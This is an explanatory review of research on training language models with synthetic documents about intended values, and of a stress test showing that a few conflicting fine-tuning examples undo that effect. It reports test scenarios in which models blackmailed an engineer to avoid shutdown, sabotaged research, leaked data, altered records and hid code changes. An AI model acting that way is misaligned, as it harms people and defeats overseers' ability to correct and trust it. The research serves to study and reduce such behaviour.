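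Kutasov and colleagues use Claude to generate the documents in stages. Claude lists about a hundred types of document, such as blog posts and podcast transcripts, and divides them into several thousand subtypes, such as a French podcast known for its doubts about AI progress. It then writes several drafts for each subtype. Another copy of Claude rewrites every draft using the constitution as a reference, and a scoring step removes documents that conflict with the constitution. Some documents are neutral about the constitution or critical of it, because the researchers want a varied collection.

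Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) argue in *Model Spec Midtraining* that examples of good behaviour do not determine what a model should learn from them. An example of an assistant refusing to leak a secret is consistent with honesty, loyalty to its employer or a habit of refusing. Documents that give the reason could determine which of these the model learns.

Kutasov and colleagues also think that where safety training has gaps, a model falls back on what pretraining taught it about AIs, including the badly behaved ones in science fiction. In one test they cite, Claude Sonnet 4 could sabotage cancer research. It did so more often when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude, as if safety training had tied good behaviour partly to the name. But the rate was still quite high when the AI was called Claude.

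### Stories and constitution documents

Anthropic's main tests are fictional dilemmas called honeypots that tempt the model to do something wrong. In the best-known one, the model handles a company's email. The emails show that an engineer is about to shut the model down, and they include evidence that the engineer is having an affair. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the engineer up to 96% of the time. In two other honeypots, the model can sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

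In their first experiment with documents, Kutasov and colleagues used only fiction. They gave a base model the constitution and prompted it to write stories about a superintelligent AI that follows it. They trained a second base model on 14 million tokens of these stories (OpenAI's document set was about 24 times as large) and then on generic chat transcripts. They compared it with a model trained only on the chat transcripts. The stories significantly reduced misbehaviour on the honeypots, although none was about blackmail or anything else in the tests.

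This result is relevant to the dispute over whether Tice and colleagues' documents worked mainly because they resembled the test. Anthropic's stories helped without resembling the tests, so close resemblance is not necessary, at least for larger models.

Training on a large set of constitution documents, with an emphasis on positive stories, reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. Kutasov and colleagues included about 12,000 stories (30 million tokens) in which an AI shows what they call good mental health. The AI sets boundaries, handles self-criticism and stays calm in difficult conversations, while the narrator describes its thoughts. Adding these stories to the other documents reduced misbehaviour by a further factor of 1.3 to 3. The researchers don't know whether the psychological detail matters or whether any stories about a kind and ethical AI would have the same effect.

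The blackmail rate kept falling as the document set grew, up to the largest size tested, about 350 million tokens. One set of over 300 million tokens lowered it from more than 60% to 25%. The smaller sets were not random samples of the larger ones, so the trend may partly reflect differences in content, though the researchers expect this effect to be small.

### Documents and chat data

To test whether the format matters, Kutasov and colleagues converted each set of documents into conversations. Claude wrote a question for each document, and a lightly rephrased version of the document served as the answer. The researchers then trained separate models on the documents and the conversations. The models trained on documents recalled the constitution better and produced fewer made-up claims about it, but they did only slightly better on open-ended questions about values.

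The researchers suggest that a base model readily absorbs new facts from documents because it learned most of its facts that way. A conversation in which the assistant states unfamiliar facts about itself might teach the model that the assistant makes things up. This plausibly explains the difference in knowledge, but the test does not show that documents are better at changing behaviour.

A small amount of well-made chat data can strongly affect a model's behaviour. The table shows Claude Sonnet 4's average rate of misbehaviour across the three honeypots after fine-tuning on different sets of conversations.

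| Fine-tuning data | Tokens | Misaligned actions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Scenarios like the tests, in which the assistant resists temptation | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar scenarios, with more reasoning about ethics in the answers | about 30 million | 3% |
| A larger set of the same kind | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face an ethical dilemma | 3 million | about 1% |

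In the advice data, the user has the dilemma and the assistant only comments on it, so the conversations are quite unlike the tests. Their quality mattered a great deal, since the rate was 19% when the researchers left out the last step, in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit the constitution better. The model trained on advice also did better on a broad automated assessment than the models trained on scenarios like the tests.

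These figures are not directly comparable with the fall from 65% to 19%, because Claude Sonnet 4 had already had safety training. But they make it doubtful that documents are the most efficient way to improve a honeypot score. Kutasov and colleagues value documents mainly as an addition to good chat data and varied reinforcement learning, and report that the benefits of the three add to one another.

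A model can also learn to recite a constitution without acting on it. The experimental models that knew the constitution better gave better answers to open-ended questions and blackmailed less, which suggests that the knowledge carried over to behaviour. But the transfer was incomplete. The models answered differently when the researchers asked what Claude thinks than when they asked "what do you think?", and this gap remained even in the released Claude Opus 4.5.

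### Four starting points for reinforcement learning

To see whether the effect lasts, Kutasov and colleagues prepared four versions of a model in the class of Claude Haiku, the smallest Claude:

| Constitution documents | Chat data before reinforcement learning |
|---|---|
| No | Generic conversations and agentic tasks, mostly harmless uses such as coding |
| Yes | The same generic data |
| Yes | High-quality examples of harmless behaviour |
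| Yes | High-quality answers to questions about the model's values and beliefs |

The researchers then trained all four versions with reinforcement learning in environments aimed at harmlessness. They chose the environments that seemed most likely to reduce misalignment without the documents. If this training had brought all four versions to the same level, the documents would have been unnecessary.

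Kutasov and colleagues report that the versions that started out more aligned stayed ahead for the whole run on the honeypots, the tests of adherence to the constitution and the automated assessment. They showed more admirable behaviour as well as less bad behaviour. In an earlier run without the documents, a scaled-down version of Anthropic's alignment training lowered the honeypot rate only slightly before progress stopped. The documents therefore seem to have contributed something that this kind of reinforcement learning did not.

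Only the comparison between the two versions with generic chat data isolates the effect of the documents. No version had high-quality chat data without documents, so the experiment can't show how much the documents add once the chat data are good. The reinforcement learning pushed the models in the same direction as the documents, so it tested whether the documents were redundant, but was a much weaker test of whether their effect would survive training for other goals.

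Anthropic's released models do not answer the question either. Claude models since Haiku 4.5 have had perfect scores on the blackmail test, but Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 had trained on similar scenarios. Anthropic has used the newer methods in every production model since Opus 4.5, but alongside other changes to its safety training. Kutasov and colleagues note that Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved much more often than Opus 4.5 in situations far from its training data. A good blackmail score is also weak evidence about other failures. In later simulations, Anthropic found agents altering records, hiding a code change, mislabelling a transcript and coaching a human proxy.

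### Identical fine-tuning, different values

An experiment by Li and colleagues provides the clearest evidence that documents can change what a model learns from later training. They wrote two specifications for a model with the same cheese preferences, such as cream cheese over Brie. One explained the preferences by a belief that good things should be affordable, the other by a fondness for American culture. They trained one copy of the Llama 3.1 8B base model on documents about each specification, then fine-tuned both copies on the same conversations about cheese.

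The copy with the affordability documents generalised to preferring cheaper and more accessible options in art, transport and fashion, while the one with the America documents generalised to more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. Because the fine-tuning was identical, the difference must come from the documents. Li and colleagues repeated the training with four random seeds, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

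Models trained on the documents and general instruction data, but not on the cheese conversations, showed the intended values less strongly. Like the early comments of Minder and colleagues, the documents worked largely by changing what the model learned from later examples.

### Fewer harmful actions in agentic tests

Li and colleagues then tried the method on a more serious problem, using a specification about self-preservation and the protection of one's goals. It explains why fear of being shut down distorts judgement and why an AI with limited knowledge should distrust the idea that the end justifies the means, and it draws on Buddhist ideas about impermanence. The fine-tuning data were single exchanges that fit the specification. In the tests, the model acts as a company's email agent, discovers that it may be replaced, and can leak data or endanger an employee to prevent this.

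The researchers used two 32-billion-parameter Qwen models that had already had assistant training, to test whether the method could improve a finished model. The documents therefore came later in training than in the cheese experiment. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) reran the tests on the weights that Li and colleagues had released. The table gives the share of misaligned actions that each group measured.

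| Training | Qwen2.5, original | Qwen2.5, repeated | Qwen3, original | Qwen3, repeated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68% | 67% | 54% | 51% |
| Fine-tuning with written reasoning | 48% | 48% | 14% | 14% |
| Documents, then the same fine-tuning | 5% | 3% | 7% | 11% |

The documents made a very large difference to Qwen2.5. On Qwen3, fine-tuning produced most of the reduction, and in the repeated test the documents lowered the rate by only about three more percentage points. Baines and colleagues also redid the fine-tuning from the released document-trained weights and got rates of 6% and 11%. The result therefore doesn't depend on one fine-tuning run, but they did not repeat the document stage.

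Li and colleagues also varied the amount of fine-tuning from 1,250 to 80,000 examples while keeping the documents at 41 million tokens. With the documents, Qwen2.5 needed about a fortieth as much fine-tuning data to reach a similar result. Qwen3 needed about a sixtieth as much when the examples had no written reasoning and a tenth as much when they did. After fine-tuning on the largest set of examples with written reasoning, Qwen3 took almost no misaligned actions, with or without the documents.

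That convergence may mean that the test had become too easy to show a remaining difference, or that enough reasoning training makes the documents unnecessary. Li and colleagues mention both possibilities and ask for harder tests. They used only one training seed for this part of the study.

### Whether the reasons matter

Li and colleagues also compared three specifications built on the same five rules, using the same amount of training data for each. The first gave only the rules, the second also explained the values behind them, and the third divided the rules into many more detailed ones until it was as long as the second. Both longer specifications led to fewer misaligned actions than the rules alone.

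The models reasoned differently when trained with explanations than with extra rules. After training on the bare rules, Qwen2.5 reinterpreted its own safety policy to justify a harmful action in 20% of cases. The extra rules lowered this to 12% and the explanations to 2%. For Qwen3, the rates were 6% with the bare rules, 2% with the extra rules and zero with the explanations.

The benefit of explanations may depend on the reasons given and on the training that follows. In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) taught another model constitutions with and without reasons for their rules, then rewarded it for breaking the rules. The reasons made little difference to its behavior. However, they derived the other rules from loyalty to America, an odd basis for a rule against causing harm, so better reasons might have worked better.

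### Traits for Gemini 3 Flash

Google DeepMind's language-model interpretability team adapted these methods to Gemini 3 Flash and described the work in an informal update in June 2026. Its documents, written in forms such as Reddit threads, emails and research papers, described a world in which Gemini has certain good traits. For the chat data, Gemini 3.1 Pro answered requests for difficult advice in a way that showed the traits without mentioning them.

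The team chose four tests that differ from the training data:

- Gemini plays a therapist, and another model plays a client who tries to get it to confirm delusions.
- Gemini has to meet a performance target and can do so by breaking a rule.
- Gemini faces the kind of threat to its autonomy that Li and colleagues used.
- An auditing model spends five turns trying to make Gemini violate one of its traits.

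Chat fine-tuning improved the results on all four, with mild to significant gains. The documents improved the results on most and often added to the effect of fine-tuning. On this evidence, the chat data were more reliable than the documents.

The models learned the traits before their behaviour changed. The team asked them abstract questions, such as which principles should guide how a language model treats people, and scored how well the answers matched the list of traits. Documents raised this score much more than chat data did, but the first models that could name the traits did not reliably show them in conversation. This is compatible with Anthropic's finding that knowledge and behaviour are correlated across models, because a model may need to know the traits to show them, but also need something more. A developer who tests only whether a model can describe the traits could easily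 overestimate how much its behaviour has changed.

The first attempts also severely damaged the models' abilities, and the team spent many person-weeks without a positive result. The damage made the safety tests hard to interpret, because a model that can no longer call tools can't send a blackmail email and may therefore look better behaved than it is. The later models' chat and coding scores were mostly unchanged.

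The team suspects that starting from a pretrained checkpoint helped, because documents can't erase chat skills that the model has not yet learned. But it also changed how it produced the documents. It planned in advance which trait each document should show, how and why, had a model criticise and rewrite the drafts, and removed patterns that recurred too often. In many early documents, a character criticised something Gemini had done and then realised that Gemini was right. The team did not test these changes separately, so the benefit of starting from a pretrained checkpoint is unconfirmed.

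Repeated patterns also caused problems in the chat data. When the team tried to teach Gemini to ask for clarification of vague requests, the model began to ask constantly, even in response to "What is 1+1?". Each example was reasonable, but the model had seen too few cases in which the trait did not apply. This problem is especially likely when a small curated set makes up a large share of late training, because little other text balances it. Mixing the chat examples with ordinary fine-tuning data helped, and the team suspects that a description of the traits should also explain when not to follow them.

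### Why the laboratories' results differ

The four laboratory experiments differ in both the documents and the training that followed:

| Experiment | Subject of the documents | Later training | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Invented AIs that face a safety decision | General fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning on mathematics, code and reasoning | No consistent gain in agentic tasks |
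| Kutasov and colleagues | Claude's constitution and stories about good AIs | Chat data, then reinforcement learning for harmlessness | Fewer harmful actions, and the lead lasted |
| Li and colleagues | A specification for the model, with reasons | Conversations that follow the specification | Far fewer harmful actions on one model, a smaller gain on the other |
| Google DeepMind | Gemini's intended traits | Conversations that show the traits | Gains on most tests |

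Alignment documents reduced blackmail in both OpenAI's and Anthropic's tests. But OpenAI's misalignment documents reduced it too, and Kutasov and colleagues' baseline skipped the document stage, so part of Anthropic's gain might have come from training on any documents about AI. The cheese experiment avoids this problem because both models trained on documents and only the explanation differed.

The disagreement is mainly about whether documents improve agentic behaviour in general. Some of OpenAI's agentic tests measured cheating on code. Kutasov and colleagues do not claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat in environments that encourage it, so the lack of a gain on those tests does not contradict them.

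The number of tokens is unlikely to explain the rest. OpenAI suggested that 340 million tokens might be too few, but Kutasov and colleagues saw a benefit from 14 million and Li and colleagues from 41 million.

During reinforcement learning, Anthropic rewarded harmless behaviour, which agrees with the documents, while OpenAI rewarded correct answers. Khursheed and colleagues suggest that earlier character training may have lasted because the later rewards did not favour the opposite behaviour. This can explain Anthropic's result, but OpenAI did not deliberately reward bad behaviour either. The training method may also matter, whatever its goal. In an invented task, Baines and colleagues found that documents had much less effect when reinforcement learning replaced supervised fine-tuning. They also found that a small share of conflicting fine-tuning examples could override what the model had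 learned from the documents.

Documents may have a stronger effect when they describe the model itself, but this does not seem to be essential. A model that learns from documents what Claude is like, and later learns that it is Claude, can apply the description directly to itself. OpenAI's documents did not provide this link. But Anthropic's first set of stories was meant to change the model's predictions about AIs in general, outside the Claude character, and it still reduced misbehaviour.

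Whether the model also saw examples of the same values in chat is probably the best-supported explanation. Li and colleagues found that documents and fine-tuning together worked far better than either alone, and OpenAI deliberately left out safety training. The explanation is incomplete, because Anthropic's documents also helped when only generic chat data followed, although those data included a small amount of material on helpful and harmless behaviour.

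**The documents differed in range and quality.** OpenAI's all had much the same plot, while Anthropic's covered a whole constitution in thousands of formats and included many stories about ordinary conversations. Google DeepMind's early failures suggest that repetitive documents can do harm, though OpenAI's model showed no loss of ability.

No experiment has separated these explanations. OpenAI or Anthropic could do so by training copies of one base model on either the scenarios of Tice and colleagues or documents about the model's own constitution, then applying reinforcement learning for either harmlessness or reasoning. With a baseline trained on unrelated documents, this would take six runs. If the constitution documents kept their effect through reasoning training, their content would be the likely cause of the disagreement. If both document sets kept their effect only through harmlessness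 training, the likely cause would be the later rewards.

### No comparison with earlier placement

None of the three projects varied the placement of the documents. All three added them after pretraining and compared the resulting model with one trained on different documents or none. Their results show what selected documents can do when added late, but not that the same documents would have done less if spread over pretraining. Minder and colleagues, however, found in their experiment that early comments changed values more than late ones.

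The closest thing to a comparison of positions in training is between starting from a base model and starting from a finished assistant. Besides Google DeepMind's point about lost chat skills, one argument for the base model is that it has no established identity yet, so it may treat the documents as a description of itself, while a finished assistant may treat them as a description of what its developers want to see. Li and colleagues used both starting points, but with different models, documents and tests, so their results can't show which is better.

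The more certain advantage of adding documents late is that training on them takes little compute. At the speed Tice and colleagues reported, adjusted for model size, one pass over 41 million tokens with a 32-billion-parameter model would take about seven hours on a single H100 processor. But Google DeepMind's weeks of failed attempts show that finding documents that work can take much longer.

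## Arcadia Impact's stress test: how little later data undoes the effect

In the laboratories' experiments, the training that followed the documents mostly showed the same values as the documents or was neutral. In September 2026, Baines and colleagues, most of whom work at the AI safety organisation Arcadia Impact, reported tests in which a small amount of the later training showed opposing values. In their main experiment, 164 short examples outweighed documents that took up 190 million tokens of training.

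### The ship-dispatch task

The researchers invented a setting called Dispatch, in which an AI clerk assigns trading runs to ships' crews. The clerk can have one of two motivations, called Coin and Charter. A Coin clerk maximises profit by choosing the crew with the lowest total quote, while a Charter clerk obeys a fictional rulebook that never mentions cost. Under the Charter, a crew qualifies if it has enough skill for the run, has completed fewer than three runs that week and holds any specialty the run requires. The run goes to the qualifying crew with the fewest runs that year, and three further rules break ties.

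Because cost is not a factor in the Charter, the researchers can make the two motivations agree or conflict by changing only the prices. In one example where they agree, five crews bid for a run of difficulty 4. Only Kest has enough skill, and it is also the cheapest crew, at 405 coins against 510 for the next. The correct answer, a single line naming Kest, fits either motivation, so Baines and colleagues call such examples ambiguous.

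They trained three base models: Gemma 3 with 12 and 27 billion parameters, and GLM-4.5-Air with 110 billion. Training had three stages:

- **Documents.** The model trained on memos, manuals and blog posts about clerks with one of the two motivations, mixed with an equal amount of replay from Ai2's midtraining data. Doses ranged from 1 million to 1 billion document tokens, counting four passes over each set. A control model trained on replay alone, with the same total number of tokens.
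- **Instruction tuning.** Every model then trained on 100 million tokens of general conversations.
- **Dispatch examples.** Finally, the model trained twice on 8,192 examples of the task. This stage used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the rest alone.

The test uses only cases where the motivations conflict. On average, the Charter's choice costs about one and a half times as much as the cheapest crew.

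### 164 examples against 190 million tokens

After ambiguous fine-tuning, GLM-4.5-Air followed the Charter in 90% of decisions if it had trained on 190 million tokens of Charter documents, and in 5% if it had trained on Coin documents. The control followed it in 37%. The documents had this effect only after the fine-tuning. Before seeing any dispatch examples, the Charter version made the Charter's choice only 33% of the time, and about a quarter of its answers were unreadable.

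Baines and colleagues then replaced 164 of the 8,192 examples, or 2%, with cases where the motivations conflict and the answer follows profit. The Charter rate fell from 90% to 13%. The table shows how often each model followed the Charter, including when the 164 answers favoured the Charter instead.

| Model and document tokens | Dispatch examples | Charter documents | Control | Coin documents |
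|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.5-Air, 190 million | All ambiguous | 90% | 37% | 5% |
| GLM-4.5-Air, 190 million | 2% favour profit | 13% | 5% | 0% |
| GLM-4.5-Air, 190 million | 2% favour the Charter | 92% | 77% | 38% |
| Gemma 27B, 190 million | All ambiguous | 75% | 43% | 12% |
| Gemma 27B, 190 million | 2% favour profit | 5% | 10% | 3% |
| Gemma 27B, 190 million | 2% favour the Charter | 91% | 85% | 78% |
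| Gemma 12B, 50 million | All ambiguous | 65% | 22% | 12% |
| Gemma 12B, 50 million | 2% favour profit | 9% | 8% | 3% |
| Gemma 12B, 50 million | 2% favour the Charter | 88% | 65% | 67% |

With 2% profit examples, the Charter documents' lead over the control shrank from 53 points to 8 on GLM-4.5-Air and disappeared on both Gemma models. Arcadia Impact's *scimt-dispatch-final-v1*, a release of the Gemma 12B weights, reports a standard deviation between runs of about 9 points in earlier work. The remaining 8-point lead could therefore be chance, but the drop from 53 points is too large for that. According to the release, the two 2% sets contain the same 164 cases in the same positions and differ only in the answers. For the Gemma 12B model with Charter documents, the result was 88% with one set and 9% with the other.

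GLM-4.5-Air with Coin documents is an exception to Baines and colleagues' summary that 2% of conflicting examples reverses the preference in either direction. After training on those examples, it still chose profit more often than the Charter, by 46% to 38%, while the control given the same examples chose profit only 9% of the time. Coin is a simpler rule than the Charter and closer to ordinary business sense, which may have helped the documents' effect persist, but it did not persist in the Gemma models with Coin documents.

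### The ratio of tokens

Baines and colleagues variously give the size of the conflicting data as 45,000, 80,000 and 180,000 tokens. The 164 examples are each between 300 and 1,200 tokens long, so they must total at least 49,000 tokens, which rules out 45,000. A total of 80,000 would mean a plausible 490 tokens per example, and 180,000 is about right for two passes over a set of that size. The conflicting data therefore probably contain about 80,000 distinct tokens.

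Dividing 190 million by 80,000 gives about 2,400, but this counts repeats for the documents and not for the examples. There are three more consistent ways to compare them:

| What is counted | Documents | Conflicting examples | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distinct tokens | 47.5 million | 80,000 | about 600 to 1 |
| Tokens processed, with repeats | 190 million | 160,000 | about 1,200 to 1 |
| Tokens included in the loss, with repeats | 190 million | about 3,200 | about 60,000 to 1 |

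The last ratio is so large because the fine-tuning loss covered only the answers, which make up about 2% of each example.

These ratios exaggerate how outnumbered the 164 conflicting examples were. Those examples made up only 2% of the fine-tuning data, but they were its only direct evidence about which motivation to follow when the two conflict, which is what the test measured. The other 8,028 examples were ambiguous and contained no evidence on that question.

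### More documents or different examples

More document tokens helped only when the fine-tuning was ambiguous. On Gemma 12B, going from 1 million to 50 million tokens raised the Charter rate from 18% to 65% after ambiguous fine-tuning, but only from 7% to 9% when 2% of the fine-tuning examples favoured profit. On GLM-4.5-Air, going from 190 million to 1 billion tokens moved the rate from 90% to 89% in the ambiguous case and from 13% to 17% in the 2% case. The documents had no effect at any dose on a fourth model, Gemma 3 4B.

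The documents were also unnecessary when all the fine-tuning examples agreed with them. When every example showed the Charter overriding profit, the controls followed the demonstrated rules about 97% of the time. Baines and colleagues also tried a balanced mix on GLM-4.5-Air, with 80% ambiguous examples, 10% favouring the Charter and 10% favouring profit. This mix removed most of the documents' effect, even though it favoured neither side.

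A test with fixed prices suggests that the Charter still influenced GLM-4.5-Air's choices after the 164 examples, but that price influenced them far more than before. After ambiguous fine-tuning, the model followed the Charter about equally often regardless of the extra cost. After fine-tuning with 2% profit examples, it followed the Charter much less often as the extra cost rose.

### Stated rules and actual choices

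The two versions of GLM-4.5-Air that followed the Charter 90% and 13% of the time were hard to tell apart in conversation. Baines and colleagues gave both a multiple-choice quiz with 14 questions on each of the Charter's seven rules for choosing a crew. They also asked each model how it would pick a crew, and counted the rules it mentioned. Finally, they asked about everyday choices between following a rule and making a profit, such as whether to honour a fairness policy that promises a supplier the next order when another supplier is cheaper. The models scored about the same throughout, and both endorsed following the rules.

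The content of the fine-tuning data could explain this. Each of the 164 answers is a line containing a crew's name, and none discusses the Charter or gives a reason to reject it. In the influence formula, later training undoes the effect of earlier training only in the directions in which it pulls the weights, so these examples should change how the model fills in an assignment much more than how it talks about assignments.

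Knowing the rules also did little to make the models follow them in the task. Telling Gemma 27B models trained on Charter documents to follow the Charter by name did not make them follow it noticeably more often, but printing the full rules in the prompt helped. Google DeepMind's models could likewise name their intended traits before they reliably showed them. Testing the Dispatch models only in conversation would not have revealed the effect of the 164 examples.

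### Rules that the fine-tuning never showed

Developers hope that documents will cover situations that their fine-tuning data leave out. To test this, Baines and colleagues left two of the Charter's seven rules out of the dispatch examples: the weekly limit on runs and the tie-break that favours crews with more deferrals. Both rules appeared in the documents, and every fine-tuning example now showed a Charter choice that cost more than the alternative.

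All models learned the five demonstrated rules almost perfectly, with or without the documents. In cases that depended on the two missing rules, the documents raised the rate of correct choices from 19% to 53% on GLM-4.5-Air and from 26% to 37% on Gemma 27B. The researchers call this weak generalisation. The larger model improved considerably, but it still broke the missing rules almost half the time, too often for a developer to rely on it to follow them.

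Part of this gain came from worked cases in the documents. About half of the documents work through a specific case, while the rest only describe the practice. When the researchers replaced the worked cases for the two missing rules with the same amount of description, the gain shrank. They report reductions "by a factor of" 0.73 and 0.35 for the two models, which could mean either the share lost or the share kept. On GLM-4.5-Air, the remaining gain would be about 9 points if the factor is the share lost and 25 if it is the share kept.

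In a simpler test that is easier to interpret, Gemma 12B followed the Charter 65% of the time after training on the usual documents and ambiguous fine-tuning. When the documents had no worked cases for any rule, the rate was 37%, compared with 22% for the control. About two-thirds of the effect therefore depended on worked cases. This may help explain why Tice and colleagues' scenarios, which show an AI's decision step by step, worked much better than their novels about a kind companion.

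A second invented setting, a programming language called Python 4, gave a worse result. The documents described eight unusual rules. The fine-tuning examples used four of them, such as ending every line with two semicolons, but not the other four, which included writing AND in capitals. The table shows how often the models used those other four in problems designed to call for them.

| Model | Before fine-tuning | After 256 examples | After 1,024 examples |
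|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 12B | 48% | 25% | 9% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 60% | 59% | 24% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 75% | 68% | 50% |

The researchers kept only example programs that ran without errors or warnings, so the examples should not have contradicted the missing rules. The examples never used those rules, and that alone made the models use them less. Scores on ordinary coding problems did not reveal this loss. The models solved more of the problems whose reference solutions used the missing rules, but almost always by a workaround.

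### Reinforcement learning in place of examples

Baines and colleagues also replaced the supervised dispatch examples with reinforcement learning on the same ambiguous cases. They needed a model that could reason, so they trained the base version of Gemma 4 26B on the documents and added the resulting change in weights to Google's finished assistant, a technique they call grafting.

After supervised fine-tuning, the grafted model with Charter documents followed the Charter 40% of the time and the control 20%. (The main text reports a 34-point gap, but the full results show 20.) After reinforcement learning without written reasoning, the gap was only 8 points, and both models mostly chose the cheapest crew. When the models could reason first, the documents helped moderately before reinforcement learning and slightly less after it. In its reasoning, the model often used ideas from the Charter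 to narrow the options, sometimes quoting phrases it could have seen only in the documents, but then picked the cheapest crew.

Reinforcement learning rewards answers the model itself produces, so on ambiguous cases it may strengthen whichever method the model already uses most. Before this training, the grafted Charter model chose profit more often than the Charter (32% to 26%). Strengthening that preference would explain the result, but the researchers did not test this. The comparison is also uneven, because the Charter model had trained on 190 million document tokens, while the control's document stage was matched to 50 million.

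Reinforcement learning does not always weaken what documents have taught, and in Python 4 it had the opposite effect. A grafted Gemma 4 31B at first used almost none of the rules. After a short round of supervised examples and then reinforcement learning, it used the demonstrated rules in over 70% of suitable problems and the undemonstrated ones in about 20%.

### More resistance in tests of self-preservation

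Dispatch is an artificial task, so the same thing may not happen with documents about safety. Baines and colleagues repeated Li and colleagues' self-preservation experiment, in which documents about a model's specification made the model less likely to cause harm in order to avoid being replaced. They replaced the answers in a growing share of the roughly 10,000 fine-tuning examples with answers that contradict the specification.

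With no contradictory examples, the document-trained Qwen2.5 model took harmful actions 6% of the time. The rate rose to 31% when 2% of the examples (about 200) were contradictory, and to 67%, as high as before any of this training, when 20% were. A model trained without the documents had a rate of 65% with 2% contradictory examples, so the documents still lowered the rate by 34 points at the same share of conflicting data that had removed nearly all their effect in Dispatch. Qwen3 was more resistant, and returned to its original rate only when 80% of the examples were contradictory.

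The rest of the fine-tuning data probably explains much of the difference. It was neutral in Dispatch, where it made up 98% of the examples, but supported the documents in the self-preservation test. This fits the laboratories' experience that documents work best alongside chat data that show the same values, and it makes the drop from 90% to 13% look like a worst case.

Baines and colleagues also repeated the cheese experiment, on six models, with results less favourable to the documents. They measured whether documents and cheese conversations together changed the models' values by more than the sum of their separate effects. Of twelve comparisons, six showed a clear extra effect, one a marginal effect and five none. The interaction that Li and colleagues found on one model therefore occurs in some cases but not reliably.

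### Recency as an explanation

Documents added late have an advantage over earlier web text because little training follows that could overwrite them. The dispatch examples came even later, with no training after them. On this reading, whatever strengthens late documents also favoured the dispatch examples over those documents in the stress test.

Some of the evidence supports this. The undemonstrated Python 4 rules faded under examples that never contradicted them, and a low-dose pilot for Dispatch had a similar result. jbostock's *Dispatch Coin/Charter model lineage* describes Gemma 12B models that trained on about 4 million tokens of Charter or Coin documents and then on 2,048 ambiguous examples, repeated up to 32 times, that didn't conflict with either set of documents. When the fine-tuning updated all the weights, the two models followed the Charter 35% and 13% of the time after one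 pass over the examples. After four passes the rates were 57% and 55%, and they stayed close together from then on.

Forgetting alone cannot explain the pilot, however. The model with Coin documents moved towards the Charter, which its documents had never described, so the repeated examples must have taught it something too. According to jbostock, neither model had learned the full Charter. Both often followed its rules about priority but usually broke its rules about who qualifies. The pilot also used few documents, and the main experiment used four times as many examples with only two passes.

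Other results indicate that later data had to bear on the same choice, not just be more recent, to override the documents. In the main experiment, 100 million tokens of instruction tuning came between the documents and the dispatch examples, and the documents still steered the model afterwards. The ambiguous examples were as recent as the conflicting ones, yet a model trained only on the ambiguous ones followed the Charter 90% of the time.

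The conflicting examples had several other advantages besides their position:

- They had the same form as the test, a request followed by a one-line assignment, while the documents were prose about other clerks.
- They showed the right answer directly, whereas the model had to work out from the documents how to apply a rule.
- The peak learning rate was 10⁻⁴ in this stage and 10⁻⁵ for the documents. The two rates are not directly comparable, because the later stage trained only the added LoRA weights, but the examples did not have to make do with the tail of an earlier decay.

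The conflicting examples had these advantages despite making up a much smaller share of their data mix than the documents did. The documents made up half of their stage, while a batch of 32 dispatch examples contained fewer than one conflicting example on average.

The runs cannot separate the effect of order from that of format, because the documents always came first and the dispatch examples last. No run placed the documents earlier in pretraining. Arcadia Impact's *Dispatch models*, another release of weights, includes models that trained on the documents after 90 million of the 100 million tokens of instruction tuning, but Baines and colleagues compared this later placement with the usual order only after ambiguous fine-tuning. *Dispatch models* also warns that its comparison between one and four passes over the documents changes the learning-rate schedule, so it cannot isolate the effect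 of the extra passes.

The researchers could easily test the role of recency by reversing the order, training a model first on the dispatch examples with 2% favouring profit and then on the Charter documents. If the model then followed the Charter, recency would explain much of the effect. If it still chose profit, the form and directness of the examples would matter more. The researchers could also rewrite the 164 cases as documents and mix them into the end of the document stage, which would keep them late in training but remove the advantage of format.

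### How close this is to laboratory training

Baines and colleagues based their methods on published work and expect leading developers to have more effective ones. Their instruction tuning used a tenth of the tokens in OLMo 3's full post-training and left out reasoning training and reinforcement learning from human feedback. Most results come from a single run, and most concern one simple task. The final stage also contained only dispatch cases, while a developer would normally mix many kinds of conversation.

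These differences could make the documents' effect more or less durable in a laboratory's training. A laboratory's chat data would contain many examples that support the intended values, and the self-preservation test suggests that such support makes documents considerably harder to override. But a laboratory also trains for far longer after the documents than Arcadia Impact did, on more data than anyone could check by hand. If 2% of a million examples rewarded a shortcut, that would be 20,000 examples. The researchers expect any realistic pipeline to include small amounts of conflicting data and to leave some behaviours undemonstrated. They conclude that documents can improve well-specified post-training but do not reliably make up for its gaps.
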